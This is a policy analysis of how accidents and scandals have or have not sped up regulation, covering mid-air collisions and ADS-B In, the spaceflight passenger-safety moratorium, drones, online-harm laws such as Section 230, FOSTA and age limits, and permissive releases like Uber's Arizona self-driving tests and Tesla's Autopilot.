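In September 1969 an Allegheny Airlines jet and a small private plane collided near Shelbyville, Indiana, killing 83 people. The NTSB asked the FAA to "expeditiously develop and implement a collision avoidance system in all civil aircraft". A collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978, and another over Cerritos, California, killed 82 in 1986. In December 1987 Congress finally ordered airlines to install such a system, known as TCAS.

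Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their position using ADS-B Out. It has not required ADS-B In, which lets pilots see other aircraft's broadcasts. According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), the NTSB has recommended ADS-B In since 2008. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet on its approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington, and 67 people died.

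The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators a year later that ADS-B In would have given the jet's pilots 59 seconds' warning instead of 19.5, and the helicopter crew 48 seconds instead of none. Homendy (2026) also reported in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* that 211 mid-air collisions and losses of separation since 2008 had killed 281 people. Most of the harm had come in small accidents.

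The main objection was cost. AVweb reports that several House members called ADS-B In prohibitively expensive for carriers. Homendy replied that the owner of an old light aircraft could use a tablet, a headset and a receiver costing a few hundred dollars, and that American Airlines had already fitted more than 300 of its Airbus A321s. The two sides were partly discussing the cost of different equipment. The pilots' union wants equipment built into the flight deck, which costs far more than a tablet.

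Cost-benefit analysis also helps explain why rules so often follow deaths. The FAA generally has to show that a major rule's benefits justify its costs, and it estimates those benefits largely from past accidents. A collision that investigators expect but that hasn't happened yet adds little to the estimate. The NTSB doesn't have to do this analysis before it makes a recommendation, so the two agencies can disagree for decades without either being careless.

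Within weeks of the Washington collision, the FAA used its existing powers to restrict helicopter traffic near the airport. The question of equipment for the whole fleet went to Congress. FOD News' *House Passes ALERT Act 396-10* reports that the Senate passed the ROTOR Act in late 2025, but the Pentagon withdrew its support days before the House voted, and the bill failed by one vote. The House passed the rival ALERT Act in April 2026. Victims' families told CBS News that the devices the act relied on were not ready for the market and that airlines would soon ask for waivers.

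Leaders of the two transport committees agreed on 17 November to require ADS-B In, but had not settled the rules for military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). One of the two aircraft in the collision was military.

| Accident | Deaths | Change in federal law | Months to the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | 128 | Single aviation agency, 1958 | 26 |
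| Cerritos, 1986 | 82 | TCAS on airliners, 1987 | 16 |
| ValuJet, Florida, 1996 | 110 | End of the FAA's duty to promote airlines, 1996 | 5 |
| Colgan Air, New York, 2009 | 50 | More experience and training for pilots, 2010 | 18 |
| Ethiopian Airlines, 2019 | 157 | Stricter aircraft certification, 2020 | 22 |
| Washington, 2025 | 67 | None by early December 2026 | Over 22 |

Congress is no quicker after air crashes than after other disasters. It took eight months to act after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and less than three after the Firestone recall. The ValuJet change was fast because a bill renewing the FAA's funding was already moving through Congress. Congress also doesn't always address the cause. After the Colgan crash it required airline co-pilots to have about 1,500 hours of flying experience, although both Colgan pilots had more than that. The NTSB was dissatisfied with the FAA's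 response to 11 of its 25 recommendations from the crash, one of which is still open. Aviation is more reliable because of the work the agencies do between disasters, though that work is weakest where a change is expensive or another powerful department objects.

### Space tourists

Congress has kept most of this system from covering passengers on commercial spacecraft. The FAA licenses launches and protects people on the ground, but the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 barred it for eight years from making most rules for the safety of people on board. Supporters call the moratorium a learning period, in which a young industry can try out designs before regulators set standards. Congress has extended it several times, and the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) gives the current end date as 1 January 2028.

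Commercial spaceflight passengers get warnings instead of safety standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) explains that companies must describe the risks in writing and tell passengers that the government has not certified the vehicle. Passengers also waive their claims against the company and the government.

As an exception, the FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of one. By May 2025, only one accident had met that condition. In that accident, on 31 October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California during a test flight after the co-pilot unlocked its movable tail too early. The co-pilot died, and the pilot survived with serious injuries.

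The FAA issued no new rules, and the NTSB did not ask for any. In November 2015, thirteen months after the crash, Congress extended the moratorium to 2023.

The lack of a rule is easier to defend than it sounds. The man who died was a professional test pilot, not a customer, and the company could prevent a repeat by adding a lock to the tail. A rule about that feature would have applied to only one type of spacecraft. But the case still shows a weakness in the exception, which lets the FAA respond to the last accident but gives it very little power to prevent a different one.

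The moratorium does not cover danger to people outside the spacecraft, but there too a rule can be loosened after a frightening incident. In January 2025, a SpaceX Starship exploded, and its debris made airliners over the Caribbean divert. In October 2026, as launches became more frequent, the FAA dropped a rolling limit on the risk that space debris may pose to aircraft (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*).

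### Drones

Congress first took a similar approach to small drones. A 2012 law stopped the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft, a category that included most drones people flew for fun. By 2015 airline pilots were reporting drones near airports several times a day, and one had crashed on the White House lawn. That December the FAA began requiring owners to register their drones. In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists because it violated the 2012 law, but Congress restored it seven months later and repealed the 2012 restriction in October 2018.

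In July 2016, Congress told the FAA to work on standards for remote identification, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and position. The agency finished the rule in December 2020 and began enforcing it against owners in March 2024, though no drone had brought down an airliner in that time.

Reports of drones closed Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, for much of 19 to 21 December 2018, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police never found a culprit. The closure sped up only one rule. Within three months, the government widened the no-fly zones around airports, which officials could do by redrawing a boundary. Parliament had already approved registration and online tests for drone users in summer 2018, to start in November 2019. Ministers had also already announced plans for stronger police powers, which became law only in 2021. Britain began to require remote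 identification in January 2026, nearly two years after enforcement started in the United States, which had no closure on the scale of Gatwick.

### Does waiting for harm bring faster rules?

On the evidence so far, the spaceflight exception does not lead to a rule as soon as someone gets hurt, though in principle it could. One reason is that the statute permits the FAA to act after an injury but does not require it to.

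Accidents also reveal risk slowly when flights are rare. By May 2025 companies had flown 51 licensed or permitted missions with people on board. NASA accepts a calculated risk of losing the crew of up to 1 in 270 on the commercial spacecraft it hires. If each of those 51 flights had carried that risk, the chance of at least one fatal loss would have been about 17 per cent. Several years without a fatal accident are therefore compatible with a risk tens of thousands of times higher than an airliner's.

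The moratorium also leaves the policy stream short of worked-out proposals. In 2023 the FAA said that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. It expected to issue a final rule about five years after setting up an industry committee that April, including 18 months for the committee's work. If the agency starts drafting only when the moratorium ends in January 2028, the remaining three and a half years would take it to mid-2031. The companies want to wait even longer. The committee reported in April 2025 that it saw no urgent need for a new framework, and a SpaceX executive has warned that early rules could freeze designs before the safest ones exist. That concern is serious for vehicles as different as a winged rocket plane and a capsule. But RAND, a research organisation that assessed the moratorium for Congress, did not find that it had helped the industry write voluntary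 standards, one of its intended benefits.

A crash that killed several paying passengers might still produce a law within months. The Congressional Research Service says such a crash could put pressure on Congress and the FAA to regulate quickly, whether or not the agency or the industry was ready. In 1958, Monroney could introduce a bill the day after a collision because Curtis had proposed the new agency a year earlier, whereas the FAA now has no draft passenger rule to start from.

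## Why did online harms change the law in some countries and not others?

The internet's first big accident happened before it had a regulator like the FAA. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers, and by morning it had clogged machines at most of America's major research centres. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected. But *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, explains that this figure was reportedly scaled up from an estimate for a single university. A Harvard researcher who asked users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was closer.

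The Morris worm did no permanent damage. It spread through weak passwords and two flaws in common software. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes. One vendor told auditors that a fix could require about 12 different patches, and that sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars.

The Defense Department's research agency responded within about two weeks by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team. The team had a five-person centre at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call, but no authority to compel anyone to act. GAO recommended that the president's science adviser create a group to set security policy for the whole network, which no agency then ran. His office declined, and GAO closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented". Prosecutors convicted Morris in 1990 under a 1986 computer fraud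 statute, so they didn't need a new criminal law.

So the worm quickly led to the one response that an agency could fund itself. Nobody was responsible for regulating vendors, and the auditors didn't propose giving anyone that job. In 2024, 36 years after the worm, the European Union adopted a general law requiring makers of software and connected devices to deal with security flaws.

### A ruling that led to a shield

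American internet law can change quickly. In May 1995 a New York judge held that Prodigy, an early online service, was the publisher of an allegedly libellous message posted by a user. The judge reasoned that Prodigy was like a newspaper because it removed offensive posts. Four years earlier a federal court had treated CompuServe, which exercised no such control, more like a newsstand, liable only if it knows or should know that it is selling libel. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all.

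The Senate meanwhile wanted to punish people who sent indecent material to children online. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden preferred to let parents and companies shield children from it. In *Section 230*, Cox recalls that they first wrote their measure as a separate bill opposing the Senate's. Congress passed both in February 1996, nine months after the Prodigy ruling. The Supreme Court struck down two of the indecency provisions the next year, but the Cox–Wyden measure survived as Section 230 of the Communications Act.

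Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes how broadly judges have applied it. Someone posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing, listing the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran received threats and complained to the company, which took the advertisement down, but a similar one replaced it. He sued, and in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the company even though he had told it about the posts. Other appeals courts largely followed this reasoning.

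Section 230 limited how far later harms could change the law. A California jury could punish Ford for the Pinto without waiting for Congress, but Section 230 blocked most lawsuits against platforms over users' posts, along with state laws that conflicted with it. People who wanted platforms to be liable had to persuade Congress to change the law. By 2024 Congress had amended the section only twice, in 1998 to require services to tell customers about parental controls and in 2018 to allow some claims about sex trafficking.

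### Cambridge Analytica

The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which Culpepper and colleagues later used in their survey experiment, broke in March 2018. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply on 25 May, and California passed a privacy law in June. This timing alone does not show that the scandal led to either law.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, too late to have produced the GDPR or sped it up. The European Commission proposed the regulation in January 2012, and the EU adopted it in April 2016 with the May 2018 start date already in the text. The scandal did give the new law far more publicity than a data protection rule would normally get.

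California is a less clear case. Confessore (2018), in the *New York Times Magazine*, describes how Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy San Francisco property developer, hired a small staff in early 2017 to draft a privacy measure for a statewide ballot. He could already look at the GDPR but feared that voters would find such a broad law confusing. Clarip's *Proposed California Consumer Privacy Rights Act Text* reproduces a version that went to the state's attorney general on 17 November 2017, four months before the scandal. Companies had also begun to organise against the measure. CalMatters' *Facebook—Even as it Apologizes for Scandal—Funds Campaign* reports that Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to the opposition.

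The scandal weakened that opposition. According to KQED's *Facebook, Even as It Apologizes for Scandal, Funds Campaign*, there was little reason to think that Facebook would stop fighting the measure. But Facebook stopped funding the opposition, according to the text of Confessore's article on MacSurfer, and one campaigner said that he now only had to mention "data privacy" to get a signature. The initiative's supporters collected 625,000 signatures, as IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018) reports, and the companies faced a ballot fight that by some accounts would have cost them $100 million. They also had reason to prefer an ordinary statute because legislators can amend one more easily than an initiative. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his measure if the legislature passed a compromise by 28 June. It did so that day, by 73 votes to 0 and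 36 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018).

The legislators cited Cambridge Analytica in the law's opening findings, reproduced on LegiScan, to justify the law. But Mactaggart had the money to collect signatures without a scandal, so voters would probably have decided on his measure in November 2018 anyway. If they had approved it, the scandal sped up the law by a few months. If the companies had outspent and beaten him, he might have needed another two years or more. A few months is more likely, since 56 per cent of California voters approved a stricter measure of his in 2020. The rush also hurt the drafting. In IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation*, Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the 2018 law was "hastily drafted and needs to be fixed".

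Elsewhere the scandal mostly led regulators to use powers they already had. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy settlement. Britain's data regulator fined it £500,000, the maximum under the law at the time of the misuse. Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for two days but passed no general privacy law in the years that followed.

### The sex-trafficking exception

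Congress did amend Section 230 that spring, but for a different reason. Backpage, a classified-advertising site, was the main online marketplace for commercial sex in the United States, and a 2017 Senate investigation found that it had knowingly carried advertisements for trafficked children. Victims had sued Backpage and lost because of Section 230. Facebook and the industry's main trade group endorsed a bill in late 2017, after its sponsors narrowed it. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 2 on 21 March 2018, and President Trump signed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, on 11 April.

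The government didn't need FOSTA to close Backpage. Federal authorities seized the site five days before the law was signed, according to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021). They could do so because Section 230 had never protected anyone from federal criminal charges. By March 2021, prosecutors had brought one case under FOSTA's new offence. They told GAO's auditors that the law was still new and that older statutes had worked well enough.

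FOSTA probably did frighten the operators of sites that had faced no charges. Craigslist, a much larger classified site, took down its personals section two days after the Senate vote. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared changes in 153 American cities after the two closures, according to how heavily people had used the sites for sex advertisements. It found no effect on prostitution arrests, recorded trafficking cases, rapes or killings of women. Within six months, advertising on other sites had nearly made up the loss, and about 75 per cent of the increase went to sites outside American jurisdiction.

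Arrests depend partly on how hard the police look, and the trafficking data are poor, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. It would also miss any change that happened equally in every city. Still, it is the best evidence available on whether the closures worked, and it gives little support to either side's strongest claims. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that FOSTA put sex workers in more danger. Zeng and colleagues found no rise in violence against women, but they could not measure violence against sex workers separately.

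Anti-trafficking campaigners think the exception is too narrow. NCOSE's *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA* describes a boy who reported a sexual video of himself to Twitter, which replied that it had found no violation of its policies. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that his case did not meet FOSTA's standard.

### Christchurch and Molly Russell

On 15 March 2019 an Australian gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The company removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Australia's parliament passed a law on 4 April, 20 days after the attack and weeks before a general election. It required online services to remove "abhorrent violent material" quickly or face fines of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover.

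No such bill had been before parliament, so the law came sooner than it otherwise would have, perhaps by several years. It is narrow, covering only recordings that attackers or their accomplices make of acts such as murder, terrorism, torture and rape. Parliament held no committee inquiry, and critics complained that the law left companies to guess how quickly they had to act.

New Zealand, where the Christchurch attack happened, banned most semi-automatic weapons in less than four weeks but did not pass its own law on removing material like the attack video until November 2021. It had less need to hurry because its chief censor could already ban the video, and did so within days. New Zealand and France also launched the Christchurch Call, a voluntary agreement between governments and technology companies. The United States declined to join in 2019, citing free speech, but joined two years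 later.

Britain took much longer to legislate. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017 after seeing a lot of material about self-harm and depression on Instagram and other sites. The wider public learned of her death in January 2019, when her father spoke to the BBC. A coroner found in September 2022 that online content had contributed to her death, and the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023.

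The UK government had published a green paper on internet safety a month before Molly Russell died, and it promised legislation in May 2018, before the public knew her name. Her death therefore didn't start the process, and it is hard to show that it made the process faster. Its influence on the law's content is easier to see. In late 2022, after complaints about free speech, ministers dropped the Online Safety Bill's duties on legal but harmful material for adults, but they kept and strengthened the duties to protect children. The Act also made it a crime to encourage serious self-harm.

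### American child-safety bills

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. Some described research in which teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Like the scandal that had worked against General Motors in 1966, this one had documents, a company to blame and a persuasive witness at a Senate hearing.

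Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act five months later. Its main provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps in their design to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. House Republican leaders said the bill might lead to censorship of conservative views, while civil liberties groups feared that platforms would hide material meant for gay and transgender teenagers.

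The House passed its own child-safety package in June 2026, 267 to 117. It left out the duty of care, which senators consider essential, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) describes bipartisan support for action but disagreement over the duty of care. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the version with the duty, according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Almost five years after the disclosures, the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

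The same frustration has led to more drastic proposals. In December 2025 the Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2025) announced a bill with the Republican Lindsey Graham that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law. Congress did pass a narrower law in 2025 against posting intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones.

### Age limits

No single disaster prompted Australia's second fast law. In 2024 the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, which blames phones and social media for young people's worsening mental health and proposes keeping under-16s off social media. Bereaved parents and newspapers campaigned for an age limit, and parliament passed one that November, about a week after the government introduced it. Since 10 December 2025 platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts or face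 fines of up to A$49.5 million.

By July 2026, more than 20 countries had adopted or proposed restrictions on children's use of social media, and five had them in force, according to an AFP count in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. In September, *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026) counted seven countries with measures in place or on the way. The United Arab Emirates announced a limit for under-15s in June, and Britain announced one for under-16s that month. The British limit will start on 26 May 2027, according to *Social Media Ban* (Fisher, 2026).

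The rules differ more than these totals suggest. Brazil, for example, requires platforms to check ages and link under-16s' accounts to their parents'. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) finds that governments generally prefer requirements for safer design to outright bans, which are easy to explain but hard to carry out.

Brazil's law did follow a focusing event. In August 2025 an influencer known as Felca posted a video about the sexualisation of children online, which tens of millions of people watched. The lower house passed the bill two weeks later. The Senate had passed it the year before, so the video probably sped up the law by months rather than years.

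Several of the later adopters had no comparable event. Australia had given them a working model and evidence that a government could challenge the platforms and win the vote. In Kingdon's terms, Australia's law added a proposal to other countries' policy streams. These countries therefore aren't independent cases, and 20 governments acting within two years is much weaker evidence about the effect of harm than it looks.

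### What explains the differences

| Event | Legal response | Time taken | Before the event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | California privacy law, June 2018 | 3 months | Ballot measure drafted |
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Australian removal law, April 2019 | 20 days | No bill |
| Christchurch, March 2019 | New Zealand removal law, November 2021 | 32 months | Censor could ban the video |
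| Molly Russell's story, January 2019 | Online Safety Act, October 2023 | 57 months | Government had promised a law |
| Facebook disclosures, September 2021 | No duty of care by August 2026 | Over 58 months | Narrower bills |

The type of harm explains some of this. Christchurch was a single atrocity with a video that almost nobody would defend, while Instagram's harm is spread over millions of teenagers and researchers dispute its size. But teenagers use the same apps in Sydney, London and Chicago, so the type of harm can't explain why their governments responded to them differently.

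Veto points, the places where someone can block a bill, explain more. In Australia and Britain a government with the votes in parliament can usually pass its bill, whereas an American bill has to pass two chambers whose leaders may disagree, as they did over the child-safety bills. California's ballot initiative let Mactaggart threaten to bypass the legislature, which is probably why it acted so quickly. Veto points don't explain Britain's slowness, which had more to do with the size of the task and several changes of prime minister. The Online Safety Act regulates a whole industry, so it took longer to draft than a ban on one kind of video, which takes days.

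Free-speech law has a separate effect, as similar rules in Britain and California show. Britain's data regulator introduced a code for the design of services that children use, which companies had to follow from September 2021. California's legislature unanimously passed a law modelled on it in 2022. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued, and in September 2023 a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The companies and the harm were the same in both places, and the California law had already passed the state's veto points. However, the texts differed. The California law asked companies to assess whether their services exposed children to harmful content, which made it easier to challenge as a regulation of speech.

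Industry opposition seems to matter mainly where a court or a committee can block a law. Australia's parliament passed its age limit within days despite the platforms' objections. In the United States, Facebook's support helped pass FOSTA, but FOSTA mostly threatened other companies and dealt with conduct that was already a crime. A duty of care would change how Facebook's own products work and affect lawful speech, so it attracts both corporate lobbying and sincere constitutional objections.

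A regulator probably makes more difference after a law passes than before. Australia has had an online safety commissioner since 2015, who could take on both the 2019 law and the age limit. Britain gave the Online Safety Act to Ofcom, its existing broadcasting and telecoms regulator, which still needed 17 months to bring the first main duties into force. FOSTA left enforcement to prosecutors and private plaintiffs, who by March 2021 had brought one criminal case and one civil suit, and the court had dismissed the civil suit.

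## Do permissive releases provoke rules or make the risk seem normal?

By the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, more than two billion people used Facebook, so closing it was not a realistic response. Uber, Tesla and driverless-car makers put their products on public roads before lawmakers had settled the rules for them. These were permissive releases, because either the company or the government that welcomed it chose not to use available safeguards.

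Permissive releases may speed up regulation or delay it. Under the provocation hypothesis, a company that openly disregards safety is easy to blame, so when someone gets hurt there is a scandal and lawmakers restrict the product sooner than if the company had been careful. People who suggest releasing unsafe AI to provoke a law rely on this hypothesis. Under the normalisation hypothesis, wide use creates customers, jobs and lobbyists before anyone understands the harm, and people tolerate each near miss more easily than the last.

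Both hypotheses predict a new law, so its content and timing are more informative than its existence. If permissive releases provoke rules, restrictive laws should follow soon after the harm, including in the places that had been most permissive. This hypothesis fails if those places punish one company and leave the rules unchanged. If permissive releases make the risk seem normal, the law should come late and legalise the practice largely on the companies' terms, and later harms should get weaker reactions than early ones. This hypothesis fails if governments strictly limit something that millions of people already use.

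### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The best-known account of normalisation concerns engineers and managers, not the public. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings, which were meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F.

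Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how the sociologist Diane Vaughan went to the National Archives expecting to find misconduct but found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure. Engineers could not observe the seals in flight, so they examined them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and applied a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan's 1996 book calls this the "normalization of deviance". According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for patient-safety workers, she also blames secrecy and knowledge scattered among separate groups.

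A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The *Challenger* disaster happened on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the first 24 would all have been safe about 38 per cent of the time.

Voters and legislators may not get used to risk in the same way. The public had not seen the damaged seals that NASA's engineers had, so the *Challenger* accident came as a sudden shock. It led to a federal commission and grounded the shuttle for more than two years. Near misses can therefore make an organisation's staff complacent without weakening the public's reaction to a later accident. The lesson did not last inside NASA, however. In 2003 foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on *Challenger*.

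### Breaking the law in order to change it

Some companies count on normalisation. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses its title term for entering a business where "changing the law is a significant part of the business plan". Regulatory entrepreneurs launch first, often arguing that the people who wrote the old rules could not have foreseen the new service. Companies have always lobbied, but mostly in private and to protect something that was already legal. Regulatory entrepreneurs grow quickly, at a loss if necessary, until they are "too big to ban". If officials object, they ask their users to complain. They can succeed without a new statute if the authorities quietly stop enforcing the old one.

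In 2015, Uber rallied its users against New York Mayor Bill de Blasio's plan to limit the company's growth. It added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for a car, and users sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan.

Barry and Pollman quote Yishan Wong, a technology investor, who advised start-ups to go ahead in legally doubtful areas unless they were doing something "morally egregious", such as killing people. So even an advocate of the strategy expected it to stop working once people died. Ride-hailing and automated driving both test that expectation.

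### Ride-hailing

On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver in San Francisco struck and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu and injured two members of her family as they crossed a street. Uber stressed that its insurance did not cover the driver because he had no passenger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulator warns about gaps in ride-sharing insurance* (2014). The family's lawsuit contended that he was logged on to the app.

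Susan Bonilla, a member of the state assembly, proposed that companies should insure drivers from the moment they turned the app on (ABC7, *Rideshare debate*, 2014). Her bill passed by votes of 30 to 4 and 67 to 0 (Insurance Journal, 2014), and it became law in September 2014, less than nine months after the death. This is good evidence for provocation, because the law came quickly and dealt with the gap that the death had exposed. But the state's utilities commission had already created a legal category for ride-hailing companies in 2013 (California Legislature, bill analysis, 2014). Bonilla's law put that category into statute, so it restricted the companies and also confirmed that they were legal. Insurers, an ally that most safety campaigners lack, also supported her because they wanted to know which accidents they would have to pay for.

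Elsewhere the companies had much more control over the content of the laws. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) counts 48 states that had passed ride-hailing laws in under five years. In 41 of them, the law took away some or all of cities' power to set their own rules. Emails show that Uber wrote or co-wrote the first drafts in Ohio and Oregon. In Florida, a senator's staff sent the company a draft and called it "our Uber language".

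The report comes from two groups that campaign for workers. They chose which states to study partly because the companies had been active there, so their evidence about drafting may not hold for all 41 states. Uber's draft did not become law in Oregon, which in 2018 was the last state without a statewide ride-hailing law, according to Mobility Lab. But Mobility Lab also found that the state laws were generally more relaxed than city ordinances.

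In Texas, Uber and Lyft lost a public vote on a city's rules for drivers, but the state legislature later removed the rules. They launched illegally in Austin in 2014. The city allowed them to operate but later required drivers to pass fingerprint checks and limited drivers to 12 hours of work in 24. The companies spent $8.6 million on a local vote to replace these rules, or about $200 for each vote they received, and lost. They left the city two days later. In 2017 Uber sent 26 lobbyists to the state legislature, which passed a law that removed both requirements but kept a background check without fingerprints. Both companies then returned.

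Users therefore mattered less than the phrase "too big to ban" implies. The companies needed a legislature that could overrule the city and where taxi firms, disability groups and other local opponents had less influence. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call the result "challenger capture". In their account, Uber ignored the old taxi rules, then largely got its way when governments wrote a second set of rules for companies like it. Drivers gained less than customers did.

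Later harms had little effect on federal law. In December 2019 Uber disclosed 5,981 reports of sexual assault on US trips in the previous two years. Earlier that year, a man had murdered Samantha Josephson, a student in South Carolina who mistook his car for her Uber. Within about ten weeks, South Carolina required ride-hailing drivers to display their number plates on the front of their cars. A federal law in her name was not enacted until January 2023, and it only ordered a study.

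Normalisation did not always prevent later restrictions, though. In August 2018 New York's council stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars for a year, three years after Uber had defeated a similar plan. Worry about traffic, low pay and a series of driver suicides had increased political support for a limit. London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017 and again in 2019, citing passenger safety. Uber kept operating while it appealed and won both appeals, but only after changing how it reported crimes and checked drivers' identities. Both cities had licensed ride-hailing from the start, so they did not need a new law to make the companies negotiate.

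### Arizona's welcome

California required companies to get a special registration for automated cars before testing them. Uber refused, and in December 2016 it moved its test cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey greeted them in person. "California may not want you," he said, according to 12 News, but Arizona did. The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that the state required no special permits.

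Ducey had set up an oversight committee in 2015. After a fatal crash, NTSB investigators asked whether the committee or either of two state departments had sought safety information from the companies. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that none of them had collected any. Before that crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Most were minor, but in one a safety driver had to take over to avoid a head-on collision. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. This resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, although the investigators did not show that the earlier incidents had reassured anyone.

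On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator's account was streaming a television show at the time.

The day after the crash, Uber stopped all testing on public roads. Ducey suspended its right to test in Arizona a week later, which the Arizona Daily Star called a sharp reversal of his open-door policy. But the suspension applied only to Uber, and Waymo, Google's sister company, kept testing. An order Ducey had signed 17 days before the crash stayed in force. It let companies run cars with nobody inside if they stated in writing that they met certain conditions, and the state had no procedure for checking the statements. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of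 that order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

This case counts against the idea that permissive releases provoke rules. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, an openly permissive state, the legislature wrote the permissive rules into statute. Blame also shifted away from Uber when prosecutors decided in 2019 that it was not criminally liable. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB did list the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor, and it asked NHTSA, the federal car regulator, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary.

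The death may have had more effect on a bill that didn't pass. In September 2017 the House passed a bill that would have let manufacturers sell up to 100,000 automated cars a year that did not meet existing safety standards, and would have stopped states from setting their own. The bill died in the Senate at the end of 2018. Several senators were already objecting before the crash, so the crash wasn't the only reason the bill failed, but it must have made the bill harder to pass, an effect that a count of new laws would miss.

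### Tesla and Cruise

Tesla released Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in October 2015. It steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his car, with Autopilot on, went under a lorry that neither he nor the system had braked for. NHTSA investigated and closed the case the following January without finding a defect. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop such systems from working in conditions they were not designed for. Five replied within a few months, but Tesla had still not replied four years later.

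Meanwhile, in 2020, Tesla began letting selected customers test a more ambitious system, which it sold as "Full Self-Driving", on public roads. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated or driver-assistance systems, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, almost every one it had sold in the United States. The recall, a software update that gave drivers more warnings to pay attention, came seven and a half years after the Florida death. In April 2024 NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to misuse of Autopilot and began investigating whether the update was adequate. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a young woman standing beside a parked car.

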